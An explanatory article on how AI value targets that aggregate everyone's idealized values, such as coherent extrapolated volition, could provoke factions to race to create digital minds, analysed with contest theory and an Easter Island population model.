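# Races to create minds when an AI's values are set by adding up everyone who counts

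## What is an aggregated value target, and why would anyone create minds to change it?

An aggregated value target is a goal for an artificial intelligence that comes from combining the values of many individuals, rather than from a list of aims written by programmers. Most versions start from idealized values, meaning what people would want if they had better information and more time to think. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for an AI far more capable than any human. Every such target needs a membership base (the set of individuals whose values enter the calculation) and a rule for how much each of them counts. If people can enlarge the base by creating new minds, they can shift the result, and groups that disagree about the future may create minds for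 that reason alone. No developer has built an AI with such a target, so the problem is hypothetical, and much of it depends on the details of the design.

### How the combining would work

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Although Fred decided on box A, his volition is box B, so an AI that served his volition would give him box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is dangerous. Examining Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

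CEV would do this for everyone. The AI would model each person's mind and predict how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they want to be and had grown up further with others. It would then act only where the predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky gave an example when he later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the explanatory website Arbital. Nearly everyone would object to being killed so that a machine could make paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should not interfere with those.

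Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote. In his proposal, a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused wish of 60%, and blocking something takes less agreement than bringing it about. A member's weight, meaning how far that member moves the target, therefore depends on how strong and clear the member's wishes are and how many others share them.

The size of a bloc still matters a lot. Yudkowsky imagines 80% of humanity forming one coherent bloc and 20% another, and calls it a real possibility that the 80% would vote to disenfranchise the rest. He won't forbid this in advance, because programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be deciding humanity's future themselves. He also thinks a side that wins strongly enough may need to be able to replace the whole procedure, or the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to improve. For a faction (a group that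 shares values, can create minds and wants the target to reflect those values), a dominant share could be worth more than the percentage suggests, since the winners could rewrite the rules, including the rule about who is a member.

Other ways of combining values can give a tiny group enormous weight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views bargain. In its original form, if bargaining fails, a lottery makes one member dictator. In a 2023 note to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this fallback. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% value a good future at +1 and this hell at −100. The lottery gives them a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, an average of about −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would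 hand over the entire future in exchange for being spared. Under a rule like this, a faction might not need to create many minds if it made them vicious enough. Yudkowsky accepts the point as sufficient reason not to use that fallback.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Bill Hibbard (2005) questioned whether CEV would give the AI anything to act on. He objected that a prediction of what people would come to want covers a range of possible futures, and that a single collective volition may not hold across all of them. He also objected that the proposal ignored the political struggle over who designs the AI. The second objection matters more for the creation of minds, because that is a political move made before the calculation begins.

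### Whose values count

The 2004 proposal starts with the billions of humans who exist and gives the programmers no extra vote. Yudkowsky leaves any widening of this group to its members, whose majority volition could decide on the next round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. One of his stated aims is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design, and including everyone means that nobody has to seize the project to get a say.

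The Arbital article defends the same base, with equal weight for each living person, against several wider ones. It excludes animals because including them might be a mistake, we might regret empowering their extrapolated wishes, and people who care about animals can spend some of their own weight on protecting them. It excludes the dead partly because they can't protest or withdraw support. "Everyone now alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. This last defence is as much about politics as about ethics, and it is harder to apply to digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware, whether as emulations of human brains or as new designs), because a running digital mind could protest and so, by the test used to exclude the dead, has a better claim to membership than any dead human.

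In a comment below the article, a reader doubts that the choice is so obvious. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count every human who ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. Evelyn's proposal is the interesting one here because it would reward her for having had children.

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for a far larger base that includes every sentient being, present and future, digital minds among them. He worries that an AI serving only humans might cause or permit enormous suffering among beings with no say in its goals. Following the risk researcher Seth Baum, he also argues that designers can't leave the AI to work out who counts. This seems right, and it is a problem for Yudkowsky's plan to let the members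 settle the hard cases later. Someone has to count the members before they can decide anything, so that first count is the one people would have reason to manipulate.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, illustrated the problem in a very short story. It is 2045, and the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, is a week away from running CEV. Its rival Dr. Evil has lost the race to build an AI. He can scan a brain and run it as software, but his emulations are too slow to help him catch up.

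He then notices that he doesn't need to catch up. CEV gives equal weight to every human, and an uploaded human is presumably still human, so he could upload himself and make a trillion copies. He has room to store only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical files can be compressed to little more than the size of one. Since the AI might treat identical copies as a single person, he gives each copy a slightly different experience before adding it to the archive. The trillion still fit because they share nearly all their data. If nine billion other people are alive, their combined share of the people counted falls to about 0.9%.

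If "a few hundred" means 300, whatever is unique to each copy in the archive can take up at most about one part in three billion of a full upload. Many readers will feel that such a copy is hardly a separate person, and a sensible AI might agree. But the story requires only a rule that counts individuals and an easy way to create individuals who qualify. It could also happen without a villain. Suppose a scientist who has never heard of CEV splits himself into trillions of branches, each checking one hypothesis, and plans to merge them once he has the answer. If the AI takes its count while he is still working, he dominates the result by accident.

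### From one cheat to a race

Dr. Evil acts alone and takes everyone by surprise. The situation changes when several factions can do the same thing and each knows that the others can. Suppose a world of eight billion people has two factions, A and B, with two billion members each, and the other four billion people belong to neither. For simplicity, assume that each group's weight is proportional to its size.

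| New minds | Faction A | Faction B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A adds 8 billion | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| A and B each add 8 billion | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% |

If B expects A to create minds, B can abstain and fall to 12.5%, or match A and have 41.7%. If B expects A to hold back, B can stay at 25%, or create minds and rise to 62.5%. Creating minds gives B more weight in either case, and A faces the same choice. If both create minds, the people who belong to neither faction fall from half of the membership to a sixth without having done anything. The shares in the last row aren't stable, because either side could add another eight billion minds.

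This is a proliferation race, in which each faction creates minds because its rivals do, or merely because it expects them to. A faction that doesn't want to dominate anyone might still create minds to keep its weight, much as a country might arm itself against neighbours who are arming for the same reason. The table leaves out the resources needed to create the minds, and the answer would change if these were large enough.

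### Open, closed and capped membership

How far this applies depends on the rule for who counts. Suppose a faction has 20 members in a base of 100 people, and it creates 100 new minds.

Suppose a faction with 20 of 100 members creates 100 new minds. Under an open rule, the new minds join with full weight, so the faction has 120 of 200 members and its share rises from 20% to 60%. A closed rule fixes the membership at a stated date. If that date has passed, the new minds don't join and the faction stays at 20%. A capped rule admits newcomers up to a limit, either in total or per faction. If the limit is ten per faction and no other faction adds newcomers, the faction has 30 of 110 members, or about 27%.

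Moret proposes what amounts to an open rule, in which the AI would serve all sentient beings that exist at each moment, including new ones. He rejects a simpler version in which the AI serves whoever will exist after it acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and serve those instead. In his own version, the existing members decide which minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will count, and he expects them not to let themselves be outweighed. This is a reasonable answer if the members decide as one body, but it is less reassuring if a faction can create minds on its own hardware before the AI starts, or if the faction that expects to gain already has enough weight to get its way.

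Yudkowsky's base of "existing humans" is closed only from a particular date, which the rule has to specify. If that date is the day the AI starts running, people can add minds to the base until then, as Dr. Evil does in the final week. A date before that week would have stopped him, but any date could be criticized as arbitrary.

### What a race would need

Factions would race to create minds only if the new minds count, they keep their makers' values through idealization, creating them takes few resources, and the factions foresee the aggregation rule.

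Besides accepting software as a member, the AI has to treat copies as separate individuals, and perhaps count minds that are stored but not running. Yudkowsky asks what would define an individual, as an argument against giving each person a separate wish. That question is also a problem for any rule that gives each person an equal share.

The scheme is most likely to fail at idealization. If extrapolation removes Fred's wish to kill Steve, it might also remove whatever Dr. Evil built into his copies, and a wiser Dr. Evil might want to undo the trick. The essay *Time to think about ASI constitutions* warns that extrapolated values could be quite alien to the people they came from, which would make creating minds an unreliable way to engineer a result. But a maker who understands the procedure could design minds whose values are stable under reflection and whose wishes are strong and unconfused,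 and CEV gives such wishes extra weight.

The race depends on what the factions expect, whether or not they are right. If they wrongly believe that engineered values survive idealization, they will still create the minds but gain nothing. The opposite belief can prevent a race. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to want safeguards on their own AI. He supposes that they would favour extrapolating all of humanity quite far, because they think everybody would then accept Islam. A faction this confident has no reason to create extra minds. Factions have a motive to do so if they expect disagreement to persist after idealization and expect the minds they create to still agree with them.

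Whether a faction gains by creating copies also depends on its values. Each copy of Dr. Evil may want to rule the world himself, so a trillion copies would not clearly help the original. A faction that wants a religion to flourish, or wild nature to spread to other planets, doesn't have this problem, because all of its copies want the same outcome.

Moret thinks it plausible that copying a digital mind takes far fewer resources, relative to those needed to keep it going, than human reproduction does. Dr. Evil's copies take even fewer, since he never has to run them after their one distinctive experience. A rule that counted only running minds would considerably increase the resources needed. Forecasters disagree about when anyone could make a digital mind at all.

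Finally, Dr. Evil knew the weighting rule and had a week to use it. Designers could try to keep the rule secret, but that would undercut one of CEV's main attractions. The Arbital article presents CEV as something that people with different values can agree on now, while nobody knows what it will produce, so that they can set up checks to hold later developers to it. They can hardly agree to a membership rule they haven't seen. The article also advises against using CEV for the first advanced AI. It suggests giving that AI a limited task and perhaps making CEV the goal of a second. Factions might then know the membership rule for years before it took effect, and already have advanced AI to help them make minds.

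## When does a faction gain by adding minds?

A faction gains by adding minds when the extra weight they bring is worth more to it than the resources spent creating them. That weight depends on the other factions, because every mind a rival adds dilutes the weight of the minds already there. Economists call this a contest, in which several parties spend resources to get a prize and what each receives depends on how its spending compares with everyone else's. Their usual examples are lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and wars. The standard model, from Gordon Tullock's 1980 paper on bidding for political favours, fits the creation of minds unusually well.

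### The model

Suppose faction i has bᵢ original members and xᵢ members in total, so it has created xᵢ − bᵢ minds. X is the total for everyone. If weight is proportional to numbers, the faction's share is xᵢ/X. It values the contested stake at V, which is what it would give up to have the target wholly its own way instead of wholly its rival's way, and it pays c for each added mind. It therefore nets

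V × xᵢ/X − c × (xᵢ − bᵢ).

Economists usually have to guess how spending turns into success, but here the fraction xᵢ/X is simply a faction's share of the headcount. *An Introduction to Contests*, the first chapter of Beviá and Corchón's textbook, explains that the fraction can be either a contender's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of a divided prize. An AI could likewise choose one faction's values by a weighted lottery, or compromise between factions in proportion to their weight. A faction that cares only about its average result would behave the same way in both cases.

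Adding a mind raises the faction's share by about (X − xᵢ)/X². The faction keeps adding minds as long as that increase, multiplied by V, is more than c. If k factions are alike, they all stop at the same size x, so X = kx and the increase is (k − 1)/(k²x). Setting V times this equal to c and solving for x gives

x = V(k − 1)/(k²c).

This is an equilibrium, meaning no faction would gain by changing its size while the others keep theirs. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, derives the same formula for contenders who start from nothing and proves that they have no other equilibrium. A faction that starts with fewer than x members reaches the same final size, but its original members reduce the number of minds it has to pay for.

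### What starts a race

Before anyone has created a mind, the total is some base B, which includes people who belong to no faction. The first new mind is worth its cost to faction i if

c < V(B − bᵢ)/B².

The right-hand side is the stake per existing member, V/B, multiplied by the share of the weight the faction lacks. A large existing population makes a race less likely to start, because one more mind among billions changes very little. Small factions also have more reason to start than dominant ones. With the same stake, a faction with 5% of the weight gains nineteen times as much from its first new mind as a faction with 95%.

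Suppose a world of eight billion people includes a faction of two billion that would pay 100 trillion dollars to get the target it wants. That stake is 12,500 dollars per person in the world. The faction lacks 75% of the weight, so it would start creating minds once each costs less than 75% of that amount, or about 9,400 dollars. Nobody knows what a digital mind will cost, but c is only the cost of getting a mind onto the list, and it could be close to zero if stored minds count, as Dr. Evil hopes.

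One faction is enough to start a race. Suppose a majority has 90 of 100 members and a minority has the other 10, with V = 500 and c = 1. The majority's first new mind would bring it only 0.5, less than the mind costs, so it holds back. The minority's first would bring it 4.5. If the minority grows to its best size, about 122 members, the majority's next mind is worth about 1.4, which is more than it costs, so the majority has a reason to add minds too. Both end up with 125 members. The majority's share falls from 90% to 50% and its net payoff from 450 to 215, while the minority's net payoff rises from 50 to 135. In this model, the faction that starts out larger spends less on new minds but still loses its lead.

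### An illustration with two equal factions

As an illustration, suppose factions A and B each have one unit of original members (a unit could be a billion people), V is 100, and c, the cost of a unit of new minds, is 1. If the rival has y units, a faction's best size is √(Vy/c) − y. The factions take turns, and each picks its best size given the other's current size, without thinking further ahead.

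| Move | A's units | B's units | A's share | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| A grows | 9 | 1 | 90% | 82 | 10 |
| B replies | 9 | 21 | 30% | 22 | 50 |
| A replies | 24.8 | 21 | 54% | 30 | 26 |
| B replies | 24.8 | 25 | 50% | 26 | 26 |

The two factions settle at 25 units each. The split is still 50/50, but each faction has spent 24, so it nets 26 instead of 50. The original members hold 2 of the 50 units, or 4% of the weight.

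A could try to prevent this by growing so large at once that B has no reason to reply, but that would take about 98 units, leaving A a net gain of only about 2. A smaller head start doesn't help either. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) cites an earlier result that two equal contenders reach the same outcome whether they move in turn or at the same time. With more contenders the order matters, and the paper shows that just a few moving in sequence can use up almost the whole prize. Several factions that can watch each other commit might therefore waste more than factions that act in secret.

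### More factions, cheaper minds

With five such factions, each grows to 16 units. They spend 75 in total, and each nets 5 instead of the 20 it would have without a race. In general, k equal factions together spend V(k − 1)/k − cB, so total spending gets closer to the full stake as k grows, as long as replacing the original members would take little spending.

Economists have argued for decades about how much of a prize's value contenders spend competing for it. The legal scholar Richard Posner held that together they would spend all of it. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* explains that his claim relies on free entry, because if contenders spent less than the prize was worth, newcomers would join until total spending matched its value. Tullock (2008), a reprint of the 1980 paper, opens by rejecting the assumption that contenders always spend the full value. In Corchón's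 model, contenders can do something productive instead of joining. If the prize is worth 100 and a contender could earn 1 elsewhere, ten would join and together spend 90. Entry might be easy in a race to create minds, since anyone rich enough to buy scanning equipment and storage could become a faction.

Lowering the price of creating minds doesn't reduce total spending on the race. If the price in the two-faction example falls from 1 to 0.1, each faction grows to 250 units instead of 25. Total spending rises slightly, to 49.8, and the original members' weight falls from 4% to 0.4%. The model counts all of this spending as a loss, although some of it might pay for good lives.

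The price of each new mind could also rise during a race as factions use up the available chips and electricity. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) gives a formula for this case. If doubling the number of minds quadruples the total cost, two equal factions that start from nothing spend a quarter of the stake between them instead of half. In both cases the fraction is the same whatever the size of the stake, but this is particular to Tullock's model. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a different contest, with a limited number of equal awards and some luck in who gets them. In that contest, rising costs lead contenders to spend a small fraction of the value of small awards and more than the full value of large ones. If a race to create minds worked like that, factions would waste the largest share of the stake when the stake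 was highest.

An AI might also recount its members several times before fixing the target. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies two-sided contests with many rounds, such as a best-of-seven series. Expected total spending stays below the value of the prize, but the more rounds a side must win, the closer the upper limit on spending gets to that value.

### Unequal costs

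If two factions pay different prices, Corchón's formula for unequal contenders gives faction i a share of cⱼ/(cᵢ + cⱼ), where cᵢ is its own cost per unit and cⱼ is its rival's. Suppose A still pays 1 per unit but B pays 3. A ends up with 18.75 units and B with 6.25, so A gets 75% of the weight. Together they spend 33.5, less than two equal factions would. B nets 9.25 and A nets 57.25, compared with the 50 A would have had if nobody had created any minds. In this example, a faction gains from the race once its rival pays more than about 2.3 times as much per unit, and it would then have little interest in an agreement to stop.

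Only the ratio of cost to stake matters, so a faction that pays the same price for hardware as its rival but cares three times as much about the outcome also gets 75%, just as it would if its hardware cost a third as much. The same is true of a faction whose minds each count three times as much, perhaps because it designed them to have stronger and clearer wishes.

When there are more than two factions, those with high costs may drop out. Suppose two factions pay 1 for each new mind, a third pays 2, and all three start with one unit. Once the first two have grown to about 25 units each, a new mind is worth less than 2 to the third, so it creates none. It saves money, but its share falls from a third to 2%. People who belong to no faction also lose weight this way, because they never create minds.

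### Fixed budgets

The model has no limit on a faction's spending. If the target will govern a very powerful AI indefinitely, V could easily be more than a faction owns, and its budget would then limit how many minds it adds.

Suppose V is still 100 and a unit costs 1, but A has only 10 to spend and B has 5. Both spend everything, because even their last unit is worth more than it costs. They end up with 11 and 6 units, which gives A 65% of the weight. If the price falls to 0.01, they have 1,001 and 501 units, and A's share is 67%, the same as its share of the money. A rule meant to give every person equal weight now gives roughly equal weight to every dollar. Carol wanted to weight people by their present influence, and she would get that result without having to persuade anyone.

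A faction may also have resources with no better use before the deadline. If its servers would otherwise stand idle, it loses nothing by filling them with minds, so it will do this even when little is at stake.

### Who pays within a faction

A faction with many supporters also has to get them to pay for the new minds. Each supporter benefits if the faction gains weight, whether or not they contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

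Corchón models groups whose members contribute voluntarily. If each mind costs the same, the whole group spends only as much as a single member would spend alone. Suppose each faction in the two-faction example has ten payers who each value the outcome at 10. The factions then grow to 2.5 units each instead of 25, and their total spending falls from 48 to 3. If A can enforce contributions and B can't, A grows to 9 units. None of B's members would gain by paying for another unit, so A ends up with 90% of the weight. A government or church that can tax its members may therefore beat a movement that relies on voluntary contributions, even if both care equally about the outcome.

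The political economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that this problem makes large groups spend less in total than small ones. Corchón's model doesn't generally support him. When the cost to each member rises with the amount contributed, the larger group spends more in total, although each member gives less. The result can reverse if the winners must divide the prize, as with money. But a value target is more like a law, because every supporter gets the full benefit.

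Real lobbyists often spend very little compared with what is at stake. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, and Dickson and colleagues list the behaviour of groups among the proposed explanations. If the factions are nations or movements, that explanation is a good reason to expect less spending than the basic model predicts, because each member can leave the spending to others. It is a much weaker reason if the faction is one rich person who makes copies of himself, since he has nobody else to rely on to pay.

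### When numbers count more or less than proportionally

An AI could weight factions by raising each one's number of members to a power R, so that faction i gets xᵢᴿ divided by the sum of every faction's xᴿ. With R = 1, weights are proportional to numbers, so if two factions have 80% and 20% of the members, the larger gets 80% of the weight. It gets 94% with R = 2 and 67% with R = ½. As R rises, the largest faction's share approaches 100%. Corchón reports a proof that weights must follow this formula if the rule treats all factions alike, depends only on relative numbers, and never lets a third faction alter the ratio between two others' weights.

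The equilibrium size is now R times what it was before. In the two-faction example, this has a large effect on spending.

| R | Units per faction | Total spent | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 23 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 48 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 73 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 98 | 1 |

Factions that expect a large majority to disenfranchise the rest, which Yudkowsky allows, would act as though R were well above 1, even if the AI formally gives every member equal weight.

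With two contenders and R above 2, the formula has them together spend more than the prize is worth. Tullock took this possibility seriously, but *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that it isn't an equilibrium. Each contender would expect to lose money and would rather spend nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other can win by spending almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to return. In the paper's solution, both contenders choose their spending at random. Their combined spending then never exceeds the prize on average, although both may happen to spend heavily in the same contest.

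Baye and colleagues compare this with an earlier laboratory experiment in which pairs of people competed for a prize worth 8 dollars. With R = 1, the theory predicts that a pair will spend 50% of the prize, and the subjects spent 56%. With R = 3, they spent 84%, which is far below the 150% that the old formula implies and nearer to the 97.5% to 100% that follows from random choice. So the theory does fairly well when the prize is a few dollars and the rules are simple, though the Tullock paradox suggests that it does much worse with large political stakes.

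The value of weight to a faction may not be proportional to its share either. Suppose a faction mainly wants room to live by its own values, and a share s of the weight is worth V√s to it. A quarter of the weight is then worth half as much to it as all of the weight. Two such factions would spend 33 in total, but five would spend 84, more than the 75 that five ordinary factions spend, because extra weight is worth most to those who have little. Seven would spend 106, which is more than V, but each would still net about 23. A faction that hates compromise does worse. If a share s is worth only V × s² to it, two such factions spend 48 in total, the same as two ordinary factions, but half the weight is worth just 25 to each, so each nets 1.

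### Rules that require broad agreement

Under CEV, blocking something takes less agreement than making it happen, and a detailed plan takes the most agreement. Yudkowsky gives no thresholds, but suppose the AI acts only if members with at least 80% of the weight agree, so members with more than 20% can block it.

Two equal factions with opposite aims then block each other. To win, A needs four times as many members as B, so B can keep its veto with slightly more than a quarter of A's number. If both can keep replying, A has to add four minds for every one B adds. Even if A spent its whole stake of 100, it would have 101 units, and B could block it with about 25.3. As long as avoiding defeat is worth 25 to B, A can't win by adding minds and has no reason to try.

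This protection depends on B having time to respond. If each side starts with one unit, A needs only three more to reach 80%, and it wins if it can add them just before the AI counts members. A broad-agreement rule can therefore discourage an open race and still be defeated by a small surprise addition, as in the Dr. Evil case. If B fears this, it may create some minds in advance as insurance.

The rule also makes a veto attractive to small factions. A faction with 5 of 100 members would have to create 375 minds to reach 80%, but only 19 to pass the 20% needed for a veto. A veto is most useful to factions that want to prevent something and least useful to those with a detailed plan for the future. Even a faction with no strong objections could use one if it can trade its consent for concessions. If many factions created minds to get a veto, the AI would do very little, which would suit whoever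 already has the most power outside it.

### Would copies act as a bloc?

All of this assumes that new minds want what their makers want. That assumption fails if each copy of Dr. Evil wants to rule the world himself. Some readers of the story argued that the shared wishes of the remaining 1% would then outweigh the copies' incompatible ones. Others replied that the scheme still works if he doesn't mind which Dr. Evil rules, or if he wants to destroy the world.

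A faction can gain by creating copies even if some of them are disloyal. If the disloyal ones join the rival faction, creating copies raises a faction's share only if the proportion that stay loyal is higher than the share it already has. A faction with 10% of the weight can gain even if only a fifth of its copies stay loyal, while a faction with 90% needs more than 90% of them to stay loyal. In the two-faction example, if a quarter of each side's new minds defect to the other side, total spending falls from 48 to 23. Doubts about loyalty therefore make a race smaller but don't necessarily prevent it.

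Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives reasons to expect strong loyalty. He argues that competition between emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Every copy made from one saved file starts with the same motives, so the maker can test those motives thoroughly on some copies, with staged situations and direct inspection of the software, before making more. The copies can also agree to be deleted after a short time, before their values can drift apart.

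Whether people would accept this depends partly on how they understand personal survival. Someone who believes that psychological similarity is what matters may regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He notes that the question was about a person's successor, not another copy living at the same time. He adds that the copies needn't believe in shared survival if they care enough about a common cause, as a soldier may about a country. Even a person who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another, because she wants each of them to do well.

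These arguments are persuasive for copies that work together, but less so for copies that have to count separately in a value target. The most reliable way to keep copies loyal is to keep restoring the same saved file, but the AI might then count them as one person, as Dr. Evil feared. A faction would need copies that are different enough to count separately and similar enough to agree, and it can't be sure how much difference the AI will require. Deleting copies before they change doesn't solve the problem of idealization. The AI would predict what each copy would want after much more thought and experience, so it would take account of the changes the maker had tried to prevent. The maker might learn little about those changes from testing the copies as they are now.

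## What happens when factions grow against each other over time?

In the contest described above, each faction picks its final size once. Populations usually grow over many rounds, each starting from the numbers the last one left. *Easter Island's collapse* (de la Croix and Dottori, 2008) uses a model of this kind to explain how a society could outgrow its resources even though its members think ahead. Two clans share an island. Each decides how many children its adults will have, and once those children have grown up, the clans bargain over how to divide the crop. If the talks fail, they fight and the winner takes everything, so a clan with more fighters can demand more. In the model the clans always reach a deal, and war matters only as a threat.

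### How the clans divide the crop

If clan 1 has N₁ adults and clan 2 has N₂, clan 1's share of the crop is

θ = γω + (1 − ω) × N₁^μ/(N₁^μ + N₂^μ).

The fraction at the end is clan 1's chance of winning a war. μ, which is at least 1 in the model, works like the power R in the earlier weighting rule, so a numerical advantage counts for more when μ is higher. ω is the fraction of the crop that a war would destroy. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, represents any bargaining advantage clan 1 has apart from its numbers, such as better land or a leader with religious authority. Each clan in effect gets what it could expect from fighting, plus a share of the crop saved by not fighting, with a fraction γ of those savings going to clan 1 and the rest to the other clan.

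Suppose clan 1 has 60 of the island's 100 adults and γ is ½. If a war would destroy nothing and μ is 1, clan 1 gets 60% of the crop. If μ is 2, it gets 69%. If μ is 1 but a war would destroy half the crop, it gets only 55%, because the division of half the crop no longer depends on the clans' sizes.

### Why one clan's births raise the other's

Parents in the model want children because they live on their children's support in old age. At the paper's benchmark values, a parent receives 40% of a young adult's income with one child per adult and 60% with three. More children therefore help, but each adds less than the one before, and the children also have to share the crop with everyone else.

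De la Croix and Dottori can solve the model exactly if μ is 1, a war would destroy nothing, raising children is no burden, and the crop is the same size however many people work on it. Everyone on the island then gets an equal portion. One more child reduces everyone's portion, but the rival clan bears some of the loss. The more children the rival has, the smaller the proportion by which one more mouth cuts each person's income, so having another child becomes more attractive. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of children per adult, clan 1's best choice is

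n₁ = √(N₂n₂/N₁).

Suppose the clans are equal in size and one of them has four children per adult. The other's best reply is two. The first clan's best reply to two is 1.41, the reply to that is 1.19, and so on down to one. Each clan moves in the same direction as its rival but not as far. Neither wants to change its choice when

n₁ = (N₂/N₁)^(1/3) and n₂ = (N₁/N₂)^(1/3).

If the clans start with 800 and 100 adults, the larger has half a child per adult and the smaller has two.

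| Generation | Clan 1 | Clan 2 | Total | Clan 1's share of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 100 | 900 | 89% |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 67% |
| 2 | 317 | 252 | 569 | 56% |
| 3 | 294 | 272 | 566 | 52% |
| Long run | 283 | 283 | 566 | 50% |

Each clan ends up with √(N₁N₂) members, where N₁ and N₂ are the clans' starting sizes. Equal clans have one child per adult, just enough to replace the parents, so the total population stops changing. In this example, it has fallen by more than a third by then. Clans can therefore respond to each other in every generation without runaway growth.

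### What makes the clans grow

For growth to continue, births must stay above one per adult even when the clans are equal. De la Croix and Dottori prove that, close to the solvable case, births rise if numbers matter more in war, if war destroys less, if raising children is less of a burden, or if extra workers add more to the crop. Extra workers add nothing when the parameter α is 1, and they add more as α falls.

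For two equal clans with γ = ½ and no burden from raising children, the equations give each clan s/(2 − s) children per adult, where s = μ(1 − ω) + 1 − α.

| How much numbers count (μ) | Crop lost in a war (ω) | α | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 10% | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.33 |

Births climb steeply as s approaches 2, and at 2 there is no best number of births, because each clan always wants more children than its rival. This happens, for example, if μ is 2 and a war would destroy nothing. In the last row the clans shrink, because a war would be so destructive that more fighters bring little extra food.

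The paper's simulations show the same pattern with clans of 90 and 100. With μ at 1 and a war that would destroy none of the crop, the clans have 1.036 and 0.965 children per adult, so the total hardly changes. With μ at 1.3 and a war that would destroy 10% of the crop, they have 1.465 and 1.356, and the total grows by about 41% in one generation. Neither clan gains much from the faster growth. The smaller clan's share rises from 46.9% to 49.2%, compared with 47.4% to 49.1% in the slower case.

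### When the shared resource runs out

The crop depends on a renewable resource, such as a forest, which people use up as they live. When the resource is scarce, it can regrow by a fraction δ per generation, and each person reduces that growth by b. It survives in the long run only if the total population settles below δ/b. In the solvable case, where both clans end up at √(N₁N₂), the condition is

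2b√(N₁N₂) < δ.

De la Croix and Dottori set δ at 0.08 for a generation of 20 years and b at 0.00012, so the limit is about 667 people. The clans that started with 800 and 100 settle at 566 and survive, but the resource falls to about 15% of its natural maximum. Clans starting with 1,000 and 125 would settle at 707, above the limit, and the resource would dwindle towards nothing. In the simulation with 41% growth, the clans would pass 667 within four generations if that rate continued.

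Whether the clans keep this up depends on the burden of raising children. Without that burden, a clan's births don't depend on how much of the resource is left, so the population generally keeps growing or shrinking until it dies out. With it, a failing crop makes having children less worthwhile, and births fall. De la Croix and Dottori ran two longer simulations that include this burden and let extra workers add to the crop. With μ at 1.22 and a war that would destroy 40% of the crop, the population booms and exhausts the resource after about 10 generations. With μ at 1.12 and a loss of 50%, births fall early enough for the resource to recover, and the population and resource then rise and fall in cycles. A fairly small change in the rewards for numbers can therefore decide whether the society survives.

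The clans plan only for their own lifetimes. De la Croix and Dottori point out that if the clans cared about all their descendants, they would never choose a path that ended in extinction. This is a significant limit on the model, although groups that look further ahead could still overcrowd the island.

### The dispute over Easter Island

The paper applies the model to two Pacific islands. In the account it relies on, Easter Island's population grew to more than 10,000 between about 1400 and 1600, its forest disappeared, and only about 3,000 people were left when Europeans arrived in 1722. The much smaller Tikopia stayed at around 1,200 people for centuries. De la Croix and Dottori suggest that having more people gave a group less of an advantage there. Tikopia had about 20 cyclones a decade, so its people needed time to stockpile food, and a war would have hurt them more. Its rough ground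 also probably favoured defenders.

Much of the newer evidence counts against a collapse on Easter Island (Rapa Nui) before 1722. Archaeologists often estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) did this with 244 dates in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*. They found population declines in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700, and linked them to a drier climate and pressure on farmland. They argued that people cleared the forest because they needed land, and that the clearing did not itself cause the collapse.

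DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, replied that the peak before the first decline was probably a by-product of converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years. They simulated how various population histories would show up in 201 dates and compared the results with the real record. In all four models, with and without effects from climate and forest loss, the population grew steadily until Europeans came. They concede they had too few dates to tell which model was best.

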